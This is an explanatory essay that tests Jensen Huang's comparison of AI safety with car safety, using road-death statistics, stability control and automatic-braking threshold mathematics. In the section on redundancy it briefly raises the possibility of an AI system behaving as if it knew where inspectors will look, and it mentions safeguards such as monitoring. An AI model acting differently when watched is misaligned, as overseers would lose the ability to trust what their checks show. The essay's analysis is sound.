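# Car Safety Engineering as a Precedent for AI Safety

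## What does the comparison between AI and cars claim?

Car safety engineering aims to prevent road crashes and limit the injuries they cause. Since the 1950s it has produced seat belts, airbags, anti-lock brakes, stability control and, more recently, automatic braking. Over the same decades, cars became more powerful and took over parts of the driving. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) therefore often cite the car as a precedent, a dangerous machine that became more capable and safer, but they draw quite different conclusions from it. The most prominent version of the comparison comes from Jensen Huang, president and chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers and, according to NVIDIA (2025), safety systems for self-driving cars.

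### Huang's argument

In *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2023), an October episode of the business podcast Acquired, the hosts asked Huang about the jobs that AI would displace, and he began his answer with safety. He said several industries had already shown how to build safe systems, and gave the aircraft autopilot, the cockpit with two pilots and air traffic control as examples. He drew from them the principle of "redundancy and diversity", which he said also applies to self-driving cars. Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job, and diversity means designing those components differently so that they do not fail for the same reason. For example, fog can block both pilots' view but not the controller's radar. Huang also wanted people to stay in the loop for a long time, and he opposed letting an AI system retrain itself while in use. He said developers should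 collect the data, train the model, test it and only then release it. This programme is fairly cautious and does not require developers to move fast.

The following month, Huang applied the comparison to the speed of AI development. Some people were calling for a pause on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, but Huang told Goldman Sachs that developers should accelerate as much as possible "because safety requires technology". He suggested that today's passenger cars are much safer than earlier generations because the technology has advanced. His example from AI was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT's answers more accurate and appropriate, and he wanted "a bunch more technology like that". In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the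 main model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

Jensen Huang gave the fullest version of the comparison on Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2025. In the transcript in wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang's 10,000-Word Interview* (2025), he complains that people associate power with explosions, when engineers use most technological power for safety. He says cars have stronger engines than they used to but are safer to drive because much of the power goes into handling. His examples are anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking under hard braking, and traction control, which keeps them from spinning under acceleration. Both need a computer in the car, and the one that runs traction control is more powerful than Apollo 11's. He says AI developers use their computing power in the same way. *AI Is Becoming Safer, Not Scarier, Nvidia CEO Tells Joe Rogan* (Ticong, 2025) reports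 that he called recent systems "100 times more capable" and said the extra capacity goes into breaking problems down, checking for uncertainty and doing more research where an answer looks doubtful.

That passage switches between horsepower and computing power. A stronger engine doesn't improve braking, and a carmaker could put the traction-control computer in a car with a weak engine. Huang also said, however, that more horsepower gets a driver out of trouble faster. The meaning of "safety" shifts slightly too. Rogan remarked that Huang seemed to mean accuracy and functionality, and Huang more or less agreed. In this sense, a safe system does what its user expects. Many of his opponents mean more by the word, because they also worry about a system that works perfectly for someone who wants to do harm, and about a system that pursues something its developers never intended.

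Huang's position has hardened in 2026, though not evenly. In July he told Axios, in *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, that talk of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" and that scaring people away from using it was the greater danger. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August he still allowed that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but that by mid-September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Later that month he returned to cars in a speech in New York. *Jensen Huang — AI Safety and Development Must Accelerate Together* (The Korea Daily, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that automatic emergency braking, in which a car brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision, had improved alongside engines, and that AI safety would improve with AI in the same way. *젠슨 황 "AI는 폭주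 안해… 안전 위해 기술개발 속도 더 내야"* (이, 2026), also covering the speech, reports that he called the choice between safety and speed a "false choice".

Huang objects to slowing AI development, but he accepts withholding a product. *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents* (Betz, 2026) quotes him at a summit in Scotland saying, "If it's not ready, just hold it back." The distinction between development and release works for cars because a prototype on a closed track endangers hardly anyone outside it. It works for AI only if developers can contain a model while they build and test it. Huang thinks they can, and according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut*, he thinks any laboratory that can't should close.

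### Three claims that the comparison runs together

Part of the argument is that advances in capability make new safety measures possible. This seems right. Automatic braking needs sensors, fast processors and software that can tell a pedestrian from a shadow, so no carmaker could have sold it in 1960. Similarly, a language model can check an answer against a set of documents only if it is good enough at reading them. But the claim still allows for safety equipment that needed no advance in capability, such as the seat belt, which is only a strap.

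A further claim is that people will use those means for safety. A carmaker with a better engine and better brakes can sell the improvement as speed, comfort or a lower price, and an AI company can use extra computing power to check answers or to serve more customers. In the Rogan interview, Huang said he was optimistic because people have always given new technologies their attention, which eventually makes the technologies safer. He has also used cars to make a less flattering comparison, in which people change their behavior and the car stays the same. South China Morning Post's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says society needs ‘new social norms’* (2026) reports that he said in June 2026 that society needs new norms for AI, much as children had to stop playing in the streets once cars came.

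In September, Huang proposed holding AI companies to safety through external auditors and review boards like those of the aviation and car industries. He told Goldman Sachs that existing agencies would each judge AI in their own field, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) taking cars. NHTSA is the US federal agency that sets binding safety standards for vehicles and orders recalls. Two other bodies also matter in the history of the car, though they have no such power. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, crashes cars in its own laboratory and publishes ratings. Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, does much the same in Europe with the backing of governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups. A manufacturer may legally sell a car that does badly in either programme, but buyers can look up the result.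 If these bodies explain much of the improvement in cars, then the precedent supports a weaker claim than that capability brings safety with it. It supports the claim that capable technology becomes safer when people insist on safety.

Huang's argument also depends on the methods of car and aircraft safety working for AI. He put this most directly in May 2026, in a conversation published as Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026). He said that making AI safe is no different from making an airplane safe: engineers use redundant systems and diverse sensors. His interviewer, CNBC's Becky Quick, objected that "the airplane can't decide to fly itself into the ground". Huang answered that AI systems have guardrails too, and that these had improved a great deal in two years. He added that engineers cannot foresee every malfunction, so they have to "try it out in the marketplace", and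 that planes and cars became as safe as they are only because people used them.

That answers a question about unforeseen faults well, but Quick had asked about something else. Redundancy works because a failing part does not undermine its backup. The wear on a brake pad does not depend on where the inspector will look. Evidence about brake pads cannot settle whether, or how often, an AI system could come to behave as if it knew where inspectors will look.

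### Two views opposed to Huang's

Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, both called in 2026 for pacing the development of the most advanced models so that oversight could improve. Such calls reflect the view that greater safety must reduce performance or take extra time, a sacrifice AI researchers call a safety tax or an alignment tax. Cars also offer some support for this view, since reinforcing a car's body adds weight and a crash-test programme delays its sale.

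A more pessimistic view holds that AI cannot become safe the way cars did. The physicist Max Tegmark draws the opposite lesson from cars than Huang does. He argues that society could tolerate learning from car crashes but could not tolerate learning that way from a sufficiently powerful AI. This view is easily confused with the view that safety has a price, because people who hold either may ask for a slowdown. Someone who thinks safety has a price can fully accept the car industry's methods and only want companies to pay for them. Tegmark objects to the method itself, so spending more on learning from crashes would not answer his objection.

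### What "safety" and "capability" refer to

Engineers divide car safety into passive and active safety, and a car can be excellent at one and poor at the other. Passive safety equipment, such as seat belts, airbags and crumple zones, reduces injury when a crash happens. Active safety equipment, such as anti-lock brakes, stability control and automatic braking, helps prevent the crash.

A car's capability means its speed, range of use and degree of automation. The usual scale for automation, from the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts levels by how the driving is divided between the human and the system.

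| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment, as automatic emergency braking does | Drives |
| 1 | Either steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Supervises all the time |
| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
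| 4 | Drives under certain conditions and reaches a safe stop without help | Rides, under those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Rides |

A higher level means a more capable car, but not necessarily a safer one. Automatic emergency braking, Huang's example of safety progress, is at level 0.

For an AI model, capability means the tasks it can complete. Safety again covers two sorts of work, alignment and safeguards. Alignment, which includes RLHF, is the effort to make the model itself behave as its developers and users intend. Safeguards are measures around the model, such as filters on dangerous requests, restricted permissions and monitoring, that limit the harm if it misbehaves or somebody misuses it. The "contain" and "monitor" that Huang recommended in September are safeguards. According to 이, Huang would give an AI system minimal access at first, widen it according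 to the system's ability and task, and keep watching what it does. Safeguards loosely resemble the seat belt, which protects the driver whatever caused the crash.

### Why both sides can be right about the same car

A trade-off curve gives the best safety attainable at each level of performance with a given technology. Braking makes a plain example. A car that travels at speed $v$ and slows at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

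$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop, leaving out the driver's reaction time. Suppose that a car's brakes and tyres can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. From 50 km/h it stops in about 16 metres, and from 100 km/h in about 64. A driver of this car who wants a shorter stopping distance has to go slower. There is no other way to get it.

Better brakes and tyres that slow the car by 9 metres per second every second cut the stopping distances to about 11 and 43 metres. Stopping distances also fall at every other speed, so the whole curve shifts. A driver who stays at 100 km/h gets all of the improvement as safety. At 110 the car stops in about 52 metres, so it is both faster and safer than the old car at 100. At 122 it needs the old 64 metres again, so the driver has used the entire improvement to go faster. At 140 it needs 84 metres, which makes it more dangerous than the old car at 100.

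"They advance together" describes the shift from the old curve to the new one, while "they must be traded off" describes a driver's choice along either curve. Both statements are true of this car, and much of the disagreement over Huang's "false choice" comes from comparing a claim about decades of progress with a claim about how to use current technology. The same distinction applies to his own example from AI. On a given chip, a model that checks its answers takes longer to produce them. A faster chip makes up for the delay, and the developer then decides whether to use the time saved for more checking.

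Improving both speed and brakes is also not enough to keep a driver safe. Stopping distance rises with the square of speed and falls only in proportion to braking force, so doubling both doubles the distance. To keep the distance constant, a carmaker who doubles the speed has to make the brakes four times as strong. Someone who wants to slow AI down can therefore accept that safety measures are improving but argue that they aren't improving fast enough to keep up with AI's progress. Nobody has yet written down a formula for how much they need to improve as AI advances.

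## Did cars become safer because they became more capable?

Researchers usually measure road deaths per mile driven, because more driving brings more crashes even if the cars are no worse. By that measure, American cars have become far safer to ride in. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for NHTSA, reports 28,183 deaths among occupants of cars, pickups, SUVs and vans in 1960, over 662 billion miles of travel, or 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles. By 2012 the rate had fallen 81 percent to 0.8, with 21,696 deaths over 2,653 billion miles.

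NHTSA's headline rate is higher than Kahane's because it also includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts it at 1.08 in 2014 and roughly the same, 1.10, in 2025. It was higher in between. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives 1.26 for 2023, and the rate was higher still in 2021. The newest figure, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for the first half of 2026, with an estimated 16,750 deaths. Because January to June tends to be the safer half of the year, this figure should be compared with the 1.05 for the first half of 2025.

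### The car's share of the fall

Kahane splits the 81 percent fall in the death rate into two factors. The first is an index of how dangerous the average vehicle on the road would be if drivers, roads and medicine had stayed the same, and it fell from 100 in 1960 to 44 in 2012. The second covers everything else and fell from 100 to 43. Vehicle improvements and all other changes therefore each cut the death rate by a little more than half, and together they left about 19 percent of the original risk (0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19).

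"Everything else" is a remainder, so any error in the vehicle index ends up in it. It includes the Interstate highways, guardrails, drink-driving laws, faster ambulances and better trauma care. It also includes changes that nobody planned as safety measures, such as a shrinking share of young drivers and a growing share of women, who have fewer fatal crashes. Kahane doesn't give separate figures for roads, medicine and enforcement. He reports that alcohol-impaired driving accounted for more than 40 percent of deaths in 1984 and 31 percent in 2012, but other trends, such as the move to outer suburbs with faster roads, hide the effect of this decline on the total.

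The two indices also fell at different times. By 1983 the vehicle index had fallen only to 87, while the index for everything else had fallen to 51. Most of the drop in everything else came between 1965 and 1975, as the baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous driving years and many Interstates opened. From 1983 to 2012 the vehicle index halved, while the index for everything else fell only from 51 to 43. The popular picture of the ever-safer car therefore fits the years after 1983 much better than the years before.

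Even the vehicle index depends partly on whether people use the safety equipment. Its only abrupt improvement came between 1984 and 1988, when states passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Kahane estimates that vehicle safety equipment saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and 11,292 in 1988, and most of the additional people saved had already owned cars with seat belts for years.

### Which devices saved the lives

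To estimate lives saved, Kahane started from NHTSA's evaluations of individual devices, which typically compare vehicles built just before and just after a model received the device. In his worked example, 1,000 drivers of cars with 1960 equipment die in frontal collisions with other vehicles. A steering column that collapses under the driver's chest cuts deaths by 12.1 percent, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts cut the remaining deaths by 42 percent, to 510, and airbags cut that number by 25.3 percent, to 381.

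The model runs this calculation backwards. It starts from 381 recorded deaths in modern cars, removes the safety devices in turn, starting with the newest, and calculates that the equipment saved another 619 people. Applying this method to every recorded death, with an extension for the years before 1975, gives a total of 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012.

| Equipment | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | Share | Share in 2012 alone |
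|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 54% | 56% |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 | 13% | 9% |
| Frontal airbags | 42,856 | 7% | 11% |
| Stronger door locks and hinges | 42,135 | 7% | 4% |
| Softer instrument panels and head padding | 34,477 | 6% | 5% |
| Side beams, padding and side airbags | 32,288 | 5% | 5% |
| Dual brake circuits and front disc brakes | 18,350 | 3% | 2% |
| Child seats | 9,891 | 2% | 1% |
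| Electronic stability control | 6,169 | 1% | 5% |
| Everything else | 17,630 | 3% | 2% |

Airbags and stability control need sensors to decide when to act. Even if they get credit for every life saved by side protection, which includes plain steel beams, they account for about 13 percent of the lives saved over the period. Nearly all the rest were saved by straps, padding, latches and metal that bends in the right place. The designers of these parts had to know what injures people in a crash, but they did not need a faster car or a computer. But the electronic devices' share was growing. It was about 21 percent in 2012, when only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road had stability control.

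The method also favours old devices somewhat. In the worked example, the model credits belts with 369 lives because it removes them after the airbags. If it removed them first, deaths would rise from 381 to about 657, and belts would get credit for only 276. NHTSA officially estimates that 12,174 more people would have died in 2012 if nobody had buckled up but nothing else had changed, while Kahane credits belts with saving 15,485 lives that year. Since the old devices are mostly the simple ones, the table probably understates what electronics contributed, though belts lead by a wide margin either way.

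Kahane acknowledges that the survivors are hypothetical and calls the inference "a leap of faith". He adds that if nobody had invented these devices, the many additional deaths might have led the public to demand stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have saved some of the same people.

A successor study, NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, extends the accounts to 2019 and estimates that more than 860,000 deaths have been prevented since 1968. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) estimate that the safety equipment cost Americans about $1 trillion in 2019 dollars over 52 years, including the fuel that cars burned to carry its weight. But it saved $3.7 trillion in medical bills, lost work, repairs and similar costs, not counting the value people place on staying alive and healthy.

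### From anti-lock brakes to stability control

Huang chose anti-lock brakes and traction control as his examples of power that went into safety. They support his case well, mainly because of what engineers later built on them.

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes too hard, as most do in an emergency. If the front wheels lock, the driver can't steer, and if the rear wheels lock, the car can spin. Sensors measure how fast the wheels are turning, and when a wheel is about to lock, a computer-controlled valve releases and reapplies its brake many times a second. The driver can keep braking hard and still steer.

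Traction control uses the same sensors to detect the opposite fault, a driven wheel that spins faster than the car is moving. The computer then reduces the engine's output or brakes the spinning wheel. Braking the wheel requires a pump that can build pressure while the driver's foot is off the pedal. Once a car has that pump, a computer can brake any wheel at any moment, so stability control needs little more than extra sensors and software.

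The extra sensors measure the angle of the steering wheel, the car's sideways acceleration and its yaw rate, which is how fast the car is rotating as seen from above. From the steering angle and the speed, the computer works out how fast the driver wants the car to rotate. In the simplest version the intended yaw rate is

$$r = \frac{v\,\delta}{L}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\delta$ the angle of the front wheels in radians and $L$ the distance between the axles. For a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with its front wheels turned by 2 degrees, this comes to about 15 degrees per second. Real systems adjust the figure for the behaviour of the tyres and the grip available.

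The computer then compares this with what the yaw sensor measures. Suppose the driver is in a left-hand bend and the car is rotating at only 8 degrees per second. The front tyres are sliding and the car is running wide, so the system brakes the left rear wheel. Drag on the left side pulls the nose left, into the bend. If the car is instead rotating at 25 degrees per second, its tail is swinging out and it is about to spin. The system brakes the right front wheel, and drag on the right side pulls the nose back to the right. In either case the system may also cut engine power, and it keeps measuring and correcting until the two figures match. No driver could do this, however skilled, because a car has one brake pedal for all four wheels.

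Stability control cannot create grip. The bend in the example requires a sideways acceleration of about 5 metres per second squared, and packed snow might provide half of that. On snow the car will still run wide, though more slowly and with its nose pointing forwards.

*The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) uses crash records to compare vehicles with and without anti-lock brakes. It also compares the results with those of an earlier NHTSA evaluation of stability control. "Light trucks" here means pickups, SUVs and vans.

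| Change in crash involvement | Anti-lock brakes, cars | Anti-lock brakes, light trucks | Stability control, cars | Stability control, light trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | −6% | −8% | −8% | −10% |
| Fatal crashes | −1% | +1% | −14% | −28% |
| Fatal crashes in which the vehicle leaves the road | +9% | +6% | −36% | −70% |

Anti-lock brakes show that a system can do well in performance tests and still save few lives. They prevented many minor crashes but hardly changed the number of fatal ones. Among cars, opposing effects nearly cancelled out. Cars with anti-lock brakes had 13 percent fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, but 9 percent more fatal crashes in which they left the road. In the early 1990s that increase had been about 28 percent. The increase baffled researchers, because expert drivers on test tracks had found that the system kept cars steerable and often shortened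 their stopping distance, especially in the wet. Many early owners didn't know how to use the system, and some let up on the pedal. But the increase persisted after years of public education, and Kahane and Dang could not explain it.

Stability control had a much larger effect on deaths. The figures for it come from fairly early data and measure what it adds to a vehicle that already has anti-lock brakes. Other estimates are higher. ISHN's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* reports an estimate by the injury epidemiologist Leon Robertson that vehicles with stability control have 42 percent fewer fatalities. The benefit grew as these vehicles replaced older ones. The Day's *Electronic stability control saved more than 4,100 lives between 2010 and 2014* (2016) reports NHTSA's estimate that it prevented 4,169 deaths from 2010 through 2014, 38 percent of them in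 2014.

Capability did make cars safer here, but indirectly. Anti-lock brakes had almost no effect on deaths by themselves, but stability control was built on them. Anyone who judged anti-lock brakes by fatalities alone might have dropped them, which would have delayed stability control. None of this capability was engine power, though, and stability control works partly by reducing engine power.

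### People outside the car

Over the same decades American vehicles also became more powerful, and buyers moved from cars to heavier SUVs and pickups. Weight protects the people inside a vehicle partly at the expense of the people it hits. When two vehicles meet head-on and stay together, each undergoes a change of speed that depends on the other's mass:

$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,(v_1 + v_2)$$

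When two 1,500-kilogram cars collide head-on at 50 km/h each, the velocity of each changes by 50 km/h. If one driver switches to a 2,250-kilogram pickup, the pickup's change falls to 40 km/h and the car's rises to 60 km/h, so the added weight shifts 10 km/h of the impact from one driver to the other. NHTSA found a difference in the same direction in fatal head-on crashes between cars and light trucks in 2019, where car occupants died 2.9 times as often as truck occupants. Height and structure probably contribute to that ratio as well as weight.

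A vehicle's weight matters little to a pedestrian it hits. Cars and pickups are both so much heavier than a 75-kilogram person that either one, travelling at 50 km/h, would throw the person forward at about 48 km/h. The shape of the front is more likely to matter, because a tall, blunt front strikes the chest or head, while a low one strikes the legs.

American pedestrian deaths rose after 2009, and Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) puts them at more than 7,000 a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020) links the increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths to the growing number of SUVs. That link doesn't rule out other causes, such as faster roads or distracted drivers. Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026) reports that cyclist deaths reached a 40-year high in 2025.

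Kahane's figures include little of this. The 56 percent improvement in the vehicle is an improvement in its occupants' safety. Of the 613,501 lives he counts as saved, only 2,936 (about half of one percent) were those of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. He also leaves out the effects of the shift from cars to light trucks, so the deaths that heavier vehicles cause in other people's cars don't reduce the total.

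Carmakers were able to make cars less harmful to pedestrians. The Congressional Research Service notes that a number of other countries require new vehicles to have systems that reduce harm to pedestrians in a crash, and that the US did not in 2020.

### How much depended on capability

The years since 2014 are the hardest to explain if capable cars are enough. Stability control was spreading through the fleet, and NHTSA's *Occupant Protection* shows seat belt use rising from 85.1 percent in 2010 to 90.7 percent in 2019. Yet the death rate stopped falling and then rose. The pandemic can't explain all of this, because Autobody News' *U.S. Traffic Fatalities Drop Below 40,000 for First Time Since 2020* puts the average rate for 2013 to 2019 at 1.13 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, already above the 2014 rate.

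Simons and colleagues estimate that the equipment saved 30,358 lives in 2014 and 40,099 in 2019. The increase is not a reliable measure of progress, because the method infers saved lives from recorded deaths, so its total also rises when people crash more often. The cars may well have been getting safer while people drove them in more dangerous ways or places.

Comparisons with other countries support the same conclusion. Autobody News quotes a remark that the American death rate "remains high relative to many peer nations". Britain's death rate per mile, for example, was higher than America's in 1960 and is now less than half of it, though British and American drivers buy many of the same models. The equipment in each car can hardly account for a gap that size. Speeds, road design, enforcement and the mix of vehicles are more likely explanations.

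Capability was necessary for a minority of the lives that car equipment saved, about an eighth up to 2012 and a growing share since. Stability control depended on fast electronics, so regulation could not have produced it in 1960. Most of the other lives were saved by simple devices, and the hard part was getting them into cars and getting people to use them. Simons and colleagues credit federal requirements, which rest on a 1966 law, with 27,723 of the 40,099 lives saved in 2019, and manufacturers' voluntary decisions with the rest. Manufacturers sold stability control for years before it was required, but buyers could still get a car without it until NHTSA made it compulsory on new cars from September 2011.

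## How does automatic emergency braking decide when to brake?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) fits Huang's argument better than most safety devices do, because a car can't brake for a hazard that its sensors haven't detected. Applying the brakes was the easy part, because stability control had already given cars a pump that could do it without the driver. Engineers still needed a forward-facing sensor, which they took from a comfort feature, and a rule for deciding from its readings when to brake. The rule has been harder to get right, because a car that brakes too late still crashes, and one that brakes too readily alarms its driver and may be hit from behind.

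### A sensor bought for comfort

Ordinary cruise control holds a set speed. Adaptive cruise control also slows the car when it catches up with another, so it has to measure the gap to the vehicle ahead and how quickly that gap is shrinking. Mercedes did this with radar in a system called Distronic. The company dates Distronic to 1998, but *Automotive Active Safety & Comfort Functions using Radar*, a paper from its research department and the University of Ulm, gives 1999. Carmakers sold such systems mainly as a convenience. Volvo developed its version "to make driving more comfortable", according to Volvo Cars' *Collision Warning with Auto Brake helps prevent rear-end collisions*.

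A car needs the same two measurements to foresee a rear-end collision. Honda (2003) announced what it called the world's first system to use them to brake automatically, for the Inspire saloon due that June. Mercedes introduced automatic braking more gradually. Its Distronic Plus cruise control, from 2005, could stop the car in traffic. It worked with a brake assistant that calculated the pressure needed to avoid a crash, but the assistant helped only after the driver had touched the pedal. Pre-Safe Brake, introduced in 2006, could brake without the driver touching the pedal, and Mercedes-Benz describes it as "made possible by" Distronic Plus.

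Volvo introduced a radar-based collision warning in 2006 and added a camera and automatic braking at the end of 2007. A year later it made City Safety, a simpler low-speed system, standard on the XC60. City Safety used a laser behind the windscreen instead of radar. Subaru's EyeSight system, which went on sale in Japan in 2008, also worked without radar. It used a pair of cameras to gauge distance for both cruise control and emergency braking.

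So buyers who wanted a more relaxing drive helped to pay for the sensor, and safety engineers then found another use for it. That is good evidence for one part of Huang's argument, that capability makes new safety measures possible. But the engineers couldn't simply connect the cruise control to full braking. If cruise control mistakes a road sign for a car, it slows down gently and mildly annoys the driver, but an emergency brake that makes the same mistake on a motorway could cause a pile-up.

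### From detection to braking

Suppose a car doing 100 km/h comes up behind a lorry doing 50. The gap closes at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Honda's radar could detect vehicles about 100 metres ahead, so it would pick up the lorry about seven seconds before impact.

A single echo is weak evidence, so the computer tracks the object over several measurements to work out where it is and how it is moving. It must also predict the car's own path, because on a bend a lorry in the next lane can be straight ahead of the bumper without being in the way. Honda's system estimated the path from the steering angle, the wheel speeds and the yaw rate, which are largely the same readings that stability control uses.

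If the paths cross, the computer calculates the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed:

$$T = \frac{d}{v}$$

The version of Pre-Safe Brake that Bloecher and colleagues describe, from around 2009, gives its first warning about 2.6 seconds before impact, when the lorry in the example is 36 metres away. At 1.6 seconds, or 22 metres, the system sounds three more tones and brakes at about 4 metres per second squared, about 40 percent of full braking. This slows the car somewhat and alerts a distracted driver more forcefully than any buzzer. Full braking begins about 0.6 seconds before impact.

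Other makers used the interval differently. Honda's system tugged at the seat belt two or three times. Volvo's flashed a red light onto the windscreen and pre-charged the brakes, pushing the pads against the discs so that braking would begin sooner, whether the driver or the system started it. Warnings are useful because the driver is often able to act but isn't looking. According to Volvo Cars, drivers don't brake at all in more than half of rear-end accidents. Euro NCAP's *On the Road with Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* gives the same reason for warning first at higher speeds, where the driver often still has time to avoid the crash.

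City Safety worked only up to 30 km/h and saw only 6 metres ahead, which left little time for warnings. Volvo Cars says that it calculated 50 times a second how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and intervened when the answer passed a set level. The required deceleration is

$$a_{\text{needed}} = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

A car closing at 20 km/h on a stopped car must decelerate at 2.6 metres per second squared to avoid hitting it from 6 metres away, which is ordinary braking. The required deceleration rises to 5.1 at 3 metres and 7.7 at 2 metres, which is close to the tyres' limit. The rule amounts to waiting until only an emergency stop will prevent a collision.

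### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

That rule works in town. To see why it fails on a fast road, take the braking distance $v^2/(2a)$ and divide it by the closing speed. The result is the time to collision at which a car that can slow by $a$ must begin to brake:

$$T_{\text{brake}} = \frac{v}{2a}$$

This time grows in proportion to speed. With $a$ at 9 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, a car closing at 62 mph (27.7 metres per second) must start braking 1.5 seconds and 43 metres before the obstacle. On a wet road that allows only 5 metres per second squared, it must start 2.8 seconds and 77 metres before. These figures leave out delays in the sensors, computer and brakes, and every tenth of a second of delay adds almost 3 metres.

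A driver can also steer round the obstacle. To move sideways by a distance $s$ at a sideways acceleration $a_s$ takes

$$T_{\text{steer}} = \sqrt{\frac{2s}{a_s}}$$

and speed doesn't appear in the formula. A swerve of 1.8 metres, about a car's width, at 7 metres per second squared takes 0.7 seconds whether the car is doing 30 km/h or 130.

| Closing speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer |
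|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5 s (4 m) | 0.7 s (6 m) |
| 46 km/h | 0.7 s (9 m) | 0.7 s (9 m) |
| 100 km/h (62 mph) | 1.5 s (43 m) | 0.7 s (20 m) |
| 145 km/h (90 mph) | 2.2 s (90 m) | 0.7 s (29 m) |

Below roughly 46 km/h, a driver approaching an obstacle loses the chance to steer around it before losing the chance to brake. An automatic emergency braking system can therefore wait until the driver can no longer steer clear and still stop the car in time. At higher speeds the order reverses. To avoid a crash at 100 km/h (62 mph), the system must brake 0.8 seconds before an attentive driver's last chance to steer clear. At 43 metres from a stopped car, a driver who is about to pull out around it may look identical to one who is reading a text message. If the system brakes for both, it will sometimes make an unnecessary emergency stop in front of fast traffic, which engineers call a false activation.

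Mercedes avoided the problem by waiting. In the timeline that Bloecher and colleagues give, full braking starts only after the driver's last opportunity to avoid the crash, which leaves little time to slow the car. At a closing speed of 100 km/h, full braking that starts 0.6 seconds before the predicted impact would by itself reduce the impact speed only to about 78 km/h. The earlier partial braking helps, though less than the timeline might suggest. In tests by the German motoring club ADAC, it reduced the impact speed from 50 km/h to 37.5 km/h. This removes 44 percent of the impact energy, because energy depends on the square of speed. The system, which the engineers compared to an electronic crumple zone, made crashes milder but left the driver to do most of the work of avoiding them.

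The federal standard due to take effect at the end of the decade goes further, requiring cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 mph. But in November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* proposed a delay because 2025 models couldn't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in preliminary tests. The agency also asked for data on how often cars brake without cause.

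### Where to set the threshold

Every automatic emergency braking system computes a score from its measurements and acts when the score passes a threshold. A Mercedes system that Euro NCAP assessed, for example, calculates the probability of a collision and warns the driver when that probability exceeds a critical value. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar operators, describes what choosing a threshold involves.

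Most scenes on the road are plainly harmless and cause no trouble. Consider only the ambiguous ones, and suppose that the scores of harmless scenes follow a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of real hazards follow the same curve around a higher average, $s$. This separation $s$ measures how well the sensors and software tell the two apart. If the car brakes whenever the score exceeds $c$, then

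$$\text{hazards caught} = \Phi(s - c), \qquad \text{false activations} = 1 - \Phi(c)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$.

| Separation | Hazards caught | Ambiguous harmless scenes in which the car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 99% | 25% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 99% | 4.7% |

At a separation of 3, catching 99 percent of hazards instead of 95 requires a lower threshold, which moves the system along a trade-off curve and nearly triples false activations. Increasing the separation from 3 to 4 shifts the whole curve. Compared with catching 95 percent at a separation of 3, the car can then catch the same share with about a tenth of the false activations, or 99 percent with about half as many. These numbers are illustrative, since real scores don't follow normal curves exactly, but any system that classifies uncertain scenes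 faces the same trade-off.

Real emergencies are also rare, which makes the trade-off worse than the table suggests. Suppose a car meets 1,000 ambiguous but harmless scenes for every real hazard. At a separation of 4, a system that catches 95 percent of hazards would brake falsely about nine times for each real hazard, even though it brakes in fewer than 1 percent of harmless scenes. At a separation of 3, it would brake falsely about 90 times. To keep false activations no more common than justified ones, an engineer would have to raise the threshold until the system caught only about 80 percent of hazards at a separation of 4 and about 35 percent at a separation of 3. Early designers could therefore have had good reason to accept many crashes that their systems might have prevented.

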